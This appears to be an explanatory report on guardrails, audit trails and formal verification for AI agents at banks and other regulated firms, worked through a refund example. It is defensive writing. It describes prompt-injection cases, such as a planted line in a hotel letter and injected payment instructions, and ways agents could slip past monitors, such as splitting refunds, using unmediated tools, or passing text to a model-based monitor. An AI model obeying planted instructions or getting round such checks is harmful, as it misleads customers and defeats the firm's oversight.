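# Guardrails and audit trails for AI agents in regulated industries

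## Agents, guardrails and audit trails

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools. If a customer asks about a strange charge on a bank statement, an ordinary chatbot writes a reply, while an agent with the right tools can look up the charge, read what the merchant sent, refund the money and close the case. Banks, brokers, insurers and hospitals are starting to give agents tools like these, and they use guardrails and audit trails to oversee the agents. A guardrail is a check outside the agent that allows an action the agent proposes, blocks it, or escalates it to a person for a decision. An audit trail is a retained record from which an outsider can reconstruct what happened, who did it and on whose authority.

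Agents differ widely in how much freedom they have. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, set out five levels of autonomy in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). The lowest covers software that does only what someone asks in the moment. An "assistant" plans a few steps but leaves its user to carry them out, and an "operator" completes a bounded job once someone has authorised it. In March 2026, the regulators considered the two highest levels still mostly theoretical.

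Firms are especially cautious about letting agents handle money. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of British financial firms, published a survey in October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that completed it had deployed agents. Some 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. At most 9% expected to use agents within the coming year for steps such as executing trades or initiating payments.

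The caution makes sense because a wrong action takes effect before anyone has a chance to notice the mistake, whereas a wrong answer does harm only when somebody reads it and relies on it. By the time anyone looks, an account balance or a patient's record has changed, and other systems may already have used the change. Speed makes this worse. In Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, attributed the new risks mainly to "the ability for something to be done at pace". The DRCF describes an agent that compares offers, accepts terms and pays almost simultaneously, so that its user struggles to follow. The FCA's *The Mills Review* nonetheless describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, and predicts that the risk will spread from single firms to the financial system as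 a whole.

### One refund, from message to log

Suppose a bank uses an agent to handle disputed card payments. The bank has a policy, which is a set of rules that determines which tool calls are allowed and under what conditions. The agent may refund up to £200 on its own but needs a person's approval for anything above that. It may refund each payment only once.

Suppose a customer writes that a hotel charged her £150 for a room she had cancelled. Software around the model puts her message in the model's input, along with the agent's instructions and a list of available tools. The model can only produce text, but part of its response is in a fixed format that the software recognises as a tool call, which names a program and the values to give it. The first call might be `find_payment(customer="C-208", merchant="hotel")`. The software runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input,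 and the model continues from there. After a few rounds, it produces `refund(payment="P-7781", amount=150)`.

The guardrail acts after the agent proposes a call and before the call is executed, so no money has moved yet. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes this process as a cycle of intercepting, evaluating and committing. Let *s* be the facts the policy depends on (here, which payments the bank has already refunded and which approvals exist) and *t* the proposed call. The guardrail holds *t* and computes the state that would follow from it, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), without changing the real accounts. Then it applies the policy, Π, to *s′*.

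For the £150 refund, *s′* contains one refund of payment P-7781, below the limit. The guardrail lets the call run, and *s′* becomes the current state. If the agent sends the same call again, the projected state contains two refunds of one payment, so Π(*s′*) = Block. The guardrail discards *s′*, keeps *s* and returns an explanation so that the agent can try something else. Without the once-only rule, an agent could get around the £200 limit by refunding £400 in two halves, neither of which would need approval.

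If the hotel had charged £350, the guardrail would have had to hold the call, ask someone to approve it, and release it later, which a plain yes-or-no check cannot do. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a monitor that holds effects back in this way, argues that a yes-or-no monitor will inevitably refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through, because authorisation often depends on intentions that nobody could specify in advance. The monitor must also tell the agent when a held action is not approved. Otherwise the agent carries on as if the refund had gone through, and perhaps writes to the customer that her money is on its way.

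The bank has a human in the loop for actions above £200, meaning that a person approves each one beforehand. Below £200, it has at most a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene.

Each step can leave an entry in a log. The ordered record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results is its trace, which developers want for debugging anyway. For the trace to serve as an audit trail, the bank also has to keep it, and the entries have to identify the person who approved the £350 and the policy in force that day. The record should also be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes to it can be detected.

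### What a check can know at each point

The bank can place checks on what goes into the model, on the action it proposes, and on what comes out.

An input check examines the customer's message and any attachments before the model receives them. It mainly guards against prompt injection, an instruction planted in text the agent receives to steer it away from its task. The hotel's letter might contain a line in white type saying that a supervisor has approved a refund of another payment. An input check can search for such lines, but it runs before anyone knows what the agent will do, and an innocent-looking sentence can still mislead a model. Once a read goes through, its content becomes part of the material the model works from. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) makes this explicit in its formal model of agents.

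For the same reason, a rule written into the agent's instructions is not a guardrail. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that the model receives such a rule in the same input as the untrusted text, and that this text can override the rule no matter how careful the rule's wording or the model's training.

A check on the proposed action can inspect the exact call, including the tool, the payment and the amount, but not the reason for it. The call `refund(payment="P-7781", amount=150)` is the same string whether the customer really cancelled, lied about cancelling, or never asked for a refund and a planted instruction produced the call.

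A guardrail can recover some of that history if it tracks what the agent has read. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor as an initial state, a function that decides each call, and a function that updates the state after each step the agent takes. The update can take a tool away after the agent reads untrusted text. Our bank could withdraw `refund` as soon as the agent opens a letter from outside. But almost every dispute arrives with outside text attached, so almost every refund would then go to a person.

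An output check examines what a tool returns, or what the agent is about to send to the customer. It can stop a letter that contains another customer's address or falsely promises a refund. It cannot stop a refund the agent issues through a tool, because the check runs after the tool has acted.

### Explicit rules and trained models

Guardrails also differ in how they reach a decision. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich et al., 2026) distinguishes neural guardrails from formal ones. In a neural guardrail, a trained model makes the decision. It can take in a whole conversation and judge whether the customer's story is coherent, which would be very hard to write as a rule. But it can also err unpredictably and may give different verdicts on the same case. In a formal guardrail, a program applies explicit rules. The same facts always give the same verdict, and an inspector can read the rule that produced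 it.

However, the facts must be in a form the rules can use. Nguyen and colleagues turn each event into a record with eight fields, including the actor, the recipient, the data and the authorisation. Some fields come straight from the tool call, as the £150 does. For others, they use a language model to parse ordinary prose. They acknowledge that the parser can make mistakes, and their guarantees apply only after parsing. A rule such as "refund only if the customer cancelled before the deadline" would therefore apply formal logic to facts extracted by a neural model, so the distinction between formal and neural is less clear than the names suggest. A formal policy can also have gaps. When no rule fits an event, the formal policy in *VEPA* abstains, and somebody has to decide what to do.

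### Anderson's three conditions

Neither kind of guardrail is much use if the agent can bypass it. Computer security has had a standard for this since 1972, when a panel working for the US Air Force asked how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. The panel worried most about malicious users who already had legitimate access. An agent that follows a planted instruction is in much the same position.

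*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism that implements it must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it for every such attempt, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

Tampering is the simplest to picture. An agent that can edit the file containing the £200 limit has no limit.

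The requirement that every consequential action pass through the guardrail is now usually called complete mediation. It is easy to claim this without doing the tedious work of establishing it. If the refund agent can also run scripts or write directly to the payments database, even a perfect check on `refund` leaves those routes open. *Kairos* makes the general point that a monitor at the layer where software dispatches tool calls covers only the actions an agent declares.

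*Governed MCP* (2026) openly corrects a claim about its author's experimental operating system for agents. The author first claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system went through the checking component, but withdrew the claim after a later count on a running machine found 59 paths, 43 of which did. Tool calls all went through the component, but there were six acknowledged gaps among the requests that ordinary programs make to the operating system. A bank buying a guardrail would benefit from asking for the list of paths as well as the percentage checked.

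Anderson judged GCOS III, an operating system of the time with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too large for complete analysis. The companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), equates "small enough" with being capable of proof. The three refund rules and a short program to evaluate them could plausibly meet that standard. A neural guardrail with billions of numerical weights is far from meeting it. *Ring-0 by Default* identifies a further weakness in using a model as the monitor. The model still receives text that the agent controls, so a planted instruction may pass from the agent to the monitor.

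Anderson acknowledged that meeting all three conditions still leaves some risks uncovered. A reference monitor assumes that the system has correctly identified its users and that somebody has secured the premises and the communication lines. For the bank, this matters most above £200, where the approval rule gives no protection if the guardrail cannot tell a supervisor's approval from a message falsely presented as one.

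### Three questions that people run together

A bank that describes its agent as "under control" could mean several things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

A guardrail can fail to enforce a sound rule because of a fault in its program. Suppose the rule allows the £150 refund only once, and the program counts a refund only when a confirmation arrives. If the refund goes through but the confirmation is lost, the count stays at zero. When the agent tries again, the guardrail allows a second refund and the customer receives £300.

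The bank's policy has a gap because it doesn't mention the size of the original payment. A £200 refund of a £20 taxi fare is within the limit and is the first refund of that payment, so a guardrail that enforced the policy perfectly would allow it.

Whether an outsider can establish afterwards what happened is a separate question, because both of those failures could leave an excellent record and a proper refund could leave none. If the entry for the £350 refund reads only "approved", an examiner cannot tell who approved it or whether that person had looked at the case.

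### What regulation adds

Any online shop with a refund agent has reason to care about these questions, but a bank also has to answer them to a regulator. A platform is "regulated" if it needs a licence for its business, the law requires it to keep certain records, and officials can inspect it.

A firm can unintentionally come to need authorisation because of what its agent does. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports the FCA's warning that calling itself a technology provider does not exempt a business from authorisation. Payment services and financial advice are among the activities that may require it. Firms that the FCA already regulates, and their senior managers, remain responsible for the system whether they built or bought it. According to the DRCF paper, the rules of the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection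 regulator, require traceable logs and meaningful human involvement, though duties differ by country and sector.

No single kind of evidence settles all three questions. A mathematical proof can show that no sequence of calls makes the guardrail refund a payment twice, as long as the proof describes the bank's real systems accurately. Tests on working agents show how often agent and guardrail go wrong together, but only on the cases that someone thought to write. Anderson was already sceptical of "tiger teams", who tested computers by trying to break into them. They could reveal flaws, but if they found none, "the security state of the system is unknown".

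Replaying recorded logs against a rule shows how often agents broke it in the past, provided the logs hold the facts the rule needs. Engineering specifications show what a record could establish if somebody builds the system as written. Experiments with people can show whether a reviewer catches a bad £350 refund. Legal texts establish what a firm must do. Incident reports, inspections and surveys of systems in use show what firms actually do, but these come mostly from firms that looked for problems or had to disclose them.

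## What a mathematical proof about a guardrail establishes

Formal verification means producing a computer-checked proof that a program satisfies a stated specification in every case the specification covers. For a guardrail, the statement to prove usually has this form: for every state of the surrounding systems and every action the model could output, if the action executes, the policy holds. In the notation of the refund example, *s* is the current state, *t* the proposed call, Δ(*s*, *t*) the state that would follow and Π the policy, so the statement becomes

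∀*s* ∀*t*: if *t* executes in *s*, then Π(Δ(*s*, *t*)) = Allow.

The symbol ∀ means "for every", so a proof covers even calls that nobody thought to test, including those that follow a successful prompt injection. *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*, an early proposal of this kind, therefore relied on hard constraints on the agent's actions and did not try to detect injections.

The statement rules out bad actions but doesn't guarantee that any good action will go through, so a guardrail that blocks every call satisfies it.

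### The refund rule as a formula

Let *R* be the set of payments the bank has already refunded, and *A* the set of approvals, each recorded as a payment and an amount. The guardrail may let through a refund of £*x* on payment *p* only if

*p* ∉ *R* and (*x* ≤ 200 or (*p*, *x*) ∈ *A*).

The payment must not be in the set of refunded payments, and the amount must be at most £200 unless somebody has approved it. Suppose the agent proposes three refunds in a row and nobody has approved anything.

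| Proposed refund | *R* beforehand | *p* ∉ *R* | *x* ≤ 200 or approved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £150 on P-7781 | empty | true | true | runs |
| £350 on P-9002 | P-7781 | true | false | waits for approval |
| £150 on P-7781 again | P-7781 | false | true | blocked |

The repeated call is identical to the original. It fails only because the earlier refund added P-7781 to *R*, so a check of the call alone would have allowed it.

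An agent can make any number of calls, so the proof uses induction rather than checking every possible sequence. At the start, *R* is empty and no payment has been refunded twice. Suppose no payment has been refunded twice so far, and the agent proposes another call. If the guardrail blocks the call, nothing changes. If the guardrail allows it, *p* was not in *R*, so this is the first refund of *p*, and still no payment has been refunded twice. The property therefore holds after any number of calls. The argument does not depend on which model proposed the calls, or why.

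### Containment verification

That argument assumes that the bank's software consults the formula before it moves money. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) set out to prove this assumption too. They try to verify the agent framework, the ordinary software that receives the model's output and dispatches tool calls.

They work in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They declare the model as a method that has no body and returns a value of type `Action`. Without a body, Dafny can assume nothing about the returned value beyond its type, so it must check the framework against every value of that type. Verification researchers call this "havoc". The proof must therefore hold whether the model is helpful, confused or under an attacker's control.

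Moon and Varshney then describe the system twice. An abstract description lists which events may cross the boundary between the agent and the outside world, such as reading a file or calling a tool. An operational description follows the framework's actual loop. They mainly have to show that the loop never does anything the abstract description lacks. The two must start in matching states, and each step the loop takes in response to a model action must match a step in the abstract description for the same action. If the policy holds for the abstract step, it must also hold for the matching loop step. Every run of the loop then obeys the policy, by the same kind of induction as in the refund example. A rejected action counts as an event with no effect, so the theorem limits what the framework does to the outside world as well as what it writes in its own records.

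The proof covers PocketFlow, a deliberately tiny framework whose interface has four kinds of action. The policy has three clauses: the agent may read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. Dafny took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds to check each path through the two example workflows, then compiled the verified code into Python. None of the three clauses restricts the values inside a tool call. If `refund` were on the approved list, the policy would allow a refund of any amount, so a bank would have to add its own rules and prove those as well.

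Checking the proof took little effort, but writing the specification was harder. Moon and Varshney had language models draft it, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run, and found that automatic checks can miss a defective draft. One of the workflows let an agent read documents from an approved list, but the template for the safety rule had a field for tool calls and none for documents. When the drafting model could see the workflow's code, it left the tool-call field permanently empty. The rule "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no recorded tool calls. Dafny accepted the proof, and three automatic checks meant to catch defective specifications also passed.

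### Which rules a guardrail can enforce

Moon and Varshney restrict their method to properties that a program can evaluate from the action, its arguments, the resulting event and the state of the system. The method therefore covers the £200 limit but not whether the agent's letter to the customer is truthful, because that depends on what the words mean.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes an older and more general limit. A mechanism that only watches a program run and stops it before a violation can enforce only "safety properties", which forbid some identifiable bad event. Every violation must become definite after a finite number of steps, so that nothing later could put it right. A second refund of the same payment is such an event. "Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets one" is not a safety property, because at any given moment the refund might still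 be on its way. In Schneider's example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver, but the seller can still do nothing.

Setting a deadline makes it clear when a rule has been broken, but it doesn't enable a guardrail to prevent the violation. If the bank must refund within ten days, its failure is clear on the eleventh day, but the guardrail could not stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, includes this limit in the theory by separating actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. If the hotel refunds the customer directly, the bank's guardrail can at most detect the refund.

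A monitor also has difficulty detecting leaked secrets, because whether an agent has leaked something depends partly on what it would have written had the secret been different, and the monitor observes only the run that happened. The monitor can make the leak impossible by enforcing a cruder rule, such as forbidding all outgoing messages after the agent has read a file, but this also blocks many harmless messages.

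### VeriGuard: proving the policy code

Containment verification concerns the framework, while *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a system from Google, proves properties of the policy itself once it is written as a program.

The user writes a security request in ordinary language. A language model turns it into a set of logical constraints and a Python function that returns allow or deny. The system also looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then generates tests and repairs the function until it passes. Once the function passes, the system attempts a proof using Nagini, a program verifier for Python.

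Nagini checks a contract of the form {*C*pre} *p* {*C*post}, which means that if the preconditions hold when the function *p* starts, the postconditions hold when it finishes. For the refund rule, a precondition might be that the amount is a positive number. The postcondition would be that if the function returns "allow", the payment has had no earlier refund and the amount is either at most £200 or approved. Suppose the generated function allows any amount up to £200 without checking for an earlier refund. The proof fails because the function would allow, for example, a £150 refund on a payment that had already been refunded. The language model receives the verifier's error and rewrites the code or the constraints, repeating until the proof succeeds or the system reaches a maximum number of attempts.

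All of this happens before deployment. At run time, the monitor only runs the finished function on each proposed action.

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents in ten settings, including finance. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, 51.9% of attacks succeeded on average, and the agent completed 42.1% of its legitimate tasks. With VeriGuard, no attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 63.3% of its legitimate tasks. On a benchmark of access to intensive-care records, VeriGuard made every allow-or-deny decision correctly with each of three models. On a similar benchmark for web tasks, it was correct in 95.1% to 97.2% of cases, slightly below the 98.4% of a rival system that uses a language model to verify its checks.

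These good results are weak evidence for the value of the proof. The researchers also tested a plain neural guardrail, in which a language model was given the same information and asked whether the action complied with the policy. It also reduced successful attacks to zero on all four models tested. VeriGuard's advantage was a task completion rate 12.5 to 23.1 percentage points higher, which Miculicich and colleagues attribute to more precise intervention. When they added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks had already fallen to zero before the proof step, so the benchmark could not show what the proof contributed to security.

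Results also depended heavily on how the system responded to a verdict, and a proof that the function returns the right verdict is of little use if the software does not act on it. Ending the whole task at any violation stopped every attack but also every legitimate task. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan kept task completion at 62.1% but let 11.9% of attacks succeed, since the agent could go ahead anyway. The best combination gave the agent this explanation and halted the suspicious tool call.

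A larger gap lies between the proof and the running system. The policy function needs arguments, such as the amount and whether the bank has already refunded the payment, and a language model extracts them from the agent's inputs and outputs. If the hotel's letter falsely says "no refund has yet been issued" and the model accepts this, the function receives `already_refunded = False` and returns "allow", as the contract requires. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement may miss sophisticated attacks, and that the proof is sound only if a person confirms that the generated constraints reflect what the user meant. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) present a guardrail that accepts facts only from tool results and from what the user writes, never from the model's claims. They regard VeriGuard's guarantee as stronger than theirs, but say it requires a formal contract for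 every policy.

### A probability instead of a proof

Some questions about an agent have no yes-or-no answer. A bank might want to know how likely its agent is to get stuck or issue a wrong refund, given its current state. Koohestani (2025) argues in *AgentGuard* that for systems as unpredictable as these agents, one should ask about the probability of failure, and proposes computing it while the agent runs.

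AgentGuard observes the agent and fits a Markov decision process to its behaviour. This model consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each action's possible outcomes. AgentGuard estimates the probabilities by counting past outcomes. A program called Storm then calculates, for example, the chance of reaching a given state or the expected number of steps to the end. Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs. After forming a hypothesis about a bug, it searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls the other 25%. An operator could use such a model to stop a repair that will probably keep repeating the same steps. The work is a proof of concept and does not measure how accurate the predictions are.

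Suppose a bank did this with its refund agent. The agent read an outside letter on 40 occasions and issued a wrong refund on 2 of them, so the estimated rate is 5%. With so few observations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 17%. The estimate also depends on treating "has read a letter" as a single state, which groups honest letters with planted ones. An attacker who finds a wording that works will use it every time, and the 5% estimate will no longer apply. Developers have to define AgentGuard's states by hand, so this choice is easy to get wrong. If the bank asks for the maximum probability of success, as in Koohestani's example, the answer assumes that the agent makes the best choice at every step, which real agents don't.

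*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), a related system, learned models of simulated cars and household robots from 30 recorded runs per scenario or task. For the cars, it would have taken 185 to 1,016 runs to formally guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the estimate was within ten percentage points of the truth. Even that guarantee assumes that the future depends only on the current state as the designers have defined it.

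The monitor intervenes when the estimated chance of staying safe drops below a threshold, which was hard to choose. For the cars, a threshold of 0.3 raised false alarms on none of the safe runs, 0.5 on 75% of them, and 0.7 on all of them. For the robots, the strictest setting cut unsafe outcomes from 40.63% to 2.60%, but it also cut completed tasks from 59.38% to 10.42%. Wang and colleagues got a better balance by warning the robot's language model and letting it reconsider, which gave 14.07% unsafe outcomes and 47.74% completed tasks. Probabilities like these can help a bank decide when to call in a person, but they can't replace the rule against paying twice, which the bank wants enforced every time.

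### What every proof assumes

A theorem about a guardrail is conditional. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), which presents a guardrail with rules written in the proof language Lean, lists the usual conditions for its theorem: the guardrail's information must match reality, every consequential call must pass through the guardrail, and the specification must be right. Any of these conditions can fail at the bank while the theorem remains true.

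**Complete mediation.** The bank proves its theorem about `refund`. Six months later, another team gives the agent a tool for goodwill credits to compensate customers for long waits. The agent refunds the £150 and then credits another £150 for the same complaint. The theorem still holds because no payment has been refunded twice, but the customer has received £300. Schneider warned about this problem, using the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule works only if its author has found every way to send a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

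**Truthful state data.** Suppose the guardrail reads *R* from a copy of the payments database that the bank updates overnight. An employee refunds P-7781 by hand in the morning. In the afternoon the agent proposes the same refund, the formula evaluates to true, and the bank pays it again. The same failure can occur with a live database if two agents working on one complaint both check *R* before either writes to it. Sankar and colleagues deal with this by reserving a single-use action before it runs, so that nobody can repeat it while the outcome is uncertain. Moon and Varshney's proof does not cover concurrency.

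A proof that a guardrail enforces its specification does not show that the specification is correct. The refund formula accepts an amount of −150, since −150 is less than 200. Depending on the payment system, a negative refund might take £150 from the customer. Rules can also match the policy and still permit harm. In tests on a banking benchmark, the guardrail by Yu and colleagues blocked every payment to the attacker's account. In 8 of 288 cases, however, the agent responded to an injected instruction by sending the requested money to someone the customer had paid before. The guardrail correctly allowed these payments because the policy permitted payments to known recipients.

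A proof about a guardrail also assumes that the proof checker, the compiler and the other software involved work correctly. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a data-compression program whose core has a machine-checked proof. Over a weekend, a Claude agent ran the program on more than 105 million malformed or unusual inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in the runtime that every Lean program relies on. It also crashed the program through a file-reading component that nobody had verified.

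Sometimes the fault is inside the verified part. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries marketed on their formal verification. Nine were in code without proofs, but four were in the specifications and proofs themselves, including a wrong numerical constant. A proof's assumptions can also become false after it is finished. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025) gives the example of an outside supplier changing the format of its responses. A bank therefore needs someone responsible for the list of assumptions, who reviews it whenever a tool, a database or a supplier changes.

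### Whether proofs cover only the easy part

An obvious objection is that the refund rule fits on one line, and a competent programmer could implement it correctly without a theorem prover. The hard questions are whether the customer is telling the truth, whether the bank has found every route to its money, and whether the rule is right, and the proof assumes the answers to all of them. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same objection to the broader programme of proving AI systems safe. Such a proof needs a specification and a model of the world, and somebody still has to show that the model is accurate. The speaker says of this difficulty that "you've just moved it around a bit", and argues that the time would be better spent working out directly what could go wrong.

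*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) favours formal rules but provides evidence for the objection. It examined agent policies in three benchmarks and found that simple measures, such as validating a tool's inputs or hard-coding a request for confirmation, could enforce many of the requirements. If the checks are that simple, a proof adds less.

Moon and Varshney reply that the guarantee does not depend on the model. Banks replace their models often, sometimes because a supplier withdraws an old one. Each time, the bank has to repeat its tests on working agents, and any learned failure probability describes the old agent. The proof still holds, because it already covered every action of the permitted types. It also holds for models much more capable than today's, for which past behaviour gives the least confidence.

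This seems right, and the proof is worth having for irreversible payments. Simple code does go wrong, particularly when two things happen at once, and the compression program shows that verified code can withstand a very determined search for memory errors. But the reply shows only that the theorem still holds. A more capable model is also better at finding the goodwill-credit tool, or a sentence that misleads whatever supplies the guardrail's facts. The bank may also want to give a new model a wider interface. Moon and Varshney note that if the agent can run arbitrary commands through a general-purpose shell, the guarantee reduces to that one tool. A bank that wants the proof to remain useful when it changes models therefore has to keep the list of permitted actions short, even when the new model could make good use of a longer one.

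## Turning written policies into rules a machine can check

A proof that a guardrail enforces its rules is only as good as the rules, and banks usually write their compliance rules in prose, for people to interpret. Suppose the bank's refund policy contains the sentence "Refunds to a customer above £200 need a supervisor's approval." This could mean that any single refund above £200 needs approval, or that a refund needs approval if it brings the customer's total above £200. Let *T* be the amount the bank has already refunded to the customer and *A* the set of approvals, as before. The two readings then give different rules.

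| Reading | A refund of £*x* on payment *p* may run if |
|---|---|
| Per refund | *x* ≤ 200 or (*p*, *x*) ∈ *A* |
| Running total | *T* + *x* ≤ 200 or (*p*, *x*) ∈ *A* |

If a customer disputes two hotel charges, of £150 and £120, the per-refund rule allows both refunds. Under the running-total rule, the £120 refund would bring the total to £270, so it has to wait for approval. Before the guardrail can run, somebody also has to decide whether the total covers one complaint, one day or one year. An employee could ask a manager if the question came up.

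### Ambiguity in policies written for agents

Problems like this occur even in policies that researchers wrote to test agents. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) audited two policies from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for an airline and an online shop. Using an AI tool to suggest candidates, Cao identified 17 passages that allowed more than one defensible action, 15 of them in the airline policy. For example, the airline forbids changes to basic-economy flights but lets those passengers upgrade their cabin. The policy leaves unclear whether an agent may upgrade a ticket and then change the flight. When the benchmark's maintainers revised the tasks, they allowed this workaround in one task and refused it in another, without changing the clause.

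The shop's policy lets an agent modify an order "once", without specifying whether a failed attempt counts. This caused no trouble in the tests because the shop's software changed the order's status after a modification and rejected any further ones. The bank's rule of one refund per payment has the same ambiguity, and its payments system could resolve it similarly.

Real policies are probably harder than those in earlier benchmarks. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark built around ambiguous retail policies, notes that earlier benchmarks mostly use short, simplified documents in clean language.

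One way to expose an ambiguity is to look for a case where the readings give different results, as they do for the two hotel charges. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) automates a similar step by having a language model write short scenarios that comply with one version of a policy but violate another. A bank could show such scenarios to its compliance staff and ask which ones the policy should allow, but it would still need to think of both readings first.

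### From prose to Cedar

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a pipeline that translates prose into Cedar, an open-source language for authorisation rules from Amazon Web Services (AWS). "Autoformalization" means having a model translate the prose into a formal language.

The pipeline takes in the agent's instructions, descriptions of its tools and the written policy. A program first derives a schema from the tool descriptions, listing the available actions and the inputs each accepts. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, then writes candidate Cedar rules. Cedar's software checks them and returns any errors to the model, which gets up to three more attempts. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the rules with the original text and scores them against a rubric. The loop repeats until the rules pass, and a separate program then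 enforces them while the agent works.

For the refund example, a Cedar rule could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refunds",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.pence > 0 &&
  !context.alreadyRefunded &&
  (context.pence <= 20000 || context.approved)
};
```

This is the refund formula from the previous section with the amount in pence, plus a condition that the amount is positive. Cedar denies any request that no `permit` rule covers. If the limit applies to the running total refunded to a customer, the last condition would compare `context.refundedToCustomer + context.pence` with the limit.

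Automated analysis of such rules can detect misspelled fields, rules that can never apply, and rules that contradict each other. It can also establish whether a rewritten policy permits exactly the same requests as the old one. AWS announced the release of open-source tools for this analysis in *Introducing Cedar Analysis*. However, the per-refund and running-total rules would both pass, because the analysis has no information about what the bank meant.

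Cedar also stores nothing between requests, so the bank's software has to supply `alreadyRefunded` and `approved`. Part of the policy's meaning is therefore defined outside the Cedar rule. For example, one of the clinical rules that Mondl and colleagues tested forbids a prescription unless the user has confirmed an allergy check. The rule is precise, but it relies on a flag that the software sets using a crude text search, which checks whether an earlier message from the user matches a pattern of words such as "allergy", "reviewed" or "none".

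### What the clinical test measured

Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so they used a synthetic one with 88 rules from *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. That paper used a language model to draft the policy, expanded it through a hazard analysis, and provides handwritten guardrails for 23 of the rules.

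Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs through their Cedar rules. In 300 runs of ordinary tasks, the hand-written guardrails had prevented every violation of their 23 rules. The Cedar rules would have blocked 167 of these runs. They attribute this to the Cedar rules covering more of the policy.

Cedar blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, but this is weak evidence of a good translation because a guardrail that strict might be enforcing the policy thoroughly or might be unusable. The rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing. A live agent could have responded to a refusal by asking for confirmation, but a replay cannot show whether it would have. The study did not measure how many tasks agents could still complete.

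Some of the blocking rules came from the earlier study's software, not from the written policy. Mondl and colleagues had another model copy these extra constraints to match that study. One of them requires any priority on a service request to be "stat", meaning immediate. The written policy forbids that priority unless the user asks for urgency. Together, the two rules block every non-urgent request that states a priority.

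Only the Gemini judge assessed whether the rules were faithful to the text. Mondl and colleagues report no review by clinicians. Their rule set also permits any action it does not forbid, so if the model misses a clause, the actions that clause should have restricted are allowed.

### NOMOS: checking rules before they run

NOMOS, the guardrail by Yu and colleagues, gives the model less freedom. For each type of business, a person prepares a fixed list of conditions, such as "the user has confirmed" or "the cabin is basic economy". The model links each policy clause to a condition and to the tools the clause should restrict. It does this five times, and a program keeps the links that appear in a majority of the runs.

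Before deployment, the program compares each proposed rule with the list of tools and their inputs. One clause in the shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no customer could have been authenticated. The program removed those two tools from the rule. It also catches rules that test an input the tool doesn't have, and rules that require confirmation just to look up a flight.

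These mistakes were common. The program repaired or rejected 37% of the 79 proposed airline rules and 13% of the 53 proposed shop rules. After it merged duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. In a separate experiment without any of the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

The structural checks do not show that a rule matches the policy clause it came from. The model was given an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but it produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule reversed the instruction's meaning and still passed every check. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded runs, where the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully. This kind of replay can reveal a rule that refuses too much, but not one that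 permits too much.

To measure compliance, Yu and colleagues wrote a separate set of reference rules by hand, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop. NOMOS reduced the share of the airline agent's booking changes that violated at least one of these rules from 66.3% without a guardrail to 2.6%. The shop agent's violation rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, and about half of the remaining violations involved two clauses for which NOMOS had produced no rule. The model had proposed rules from only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the shop policy's 12.

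The 66.3% violation rate without a guardrail depends on how one reads the rule that the airline's agent must obtain the customer's explicit confirmation before changing a booking. If the agent lists three changes and the customer answers "yes", that might cover all three or only the next one. Yu and colleagues required a new confirmation for each change. If one "yes" covers everything on the list, the rate drops to 36.8%.

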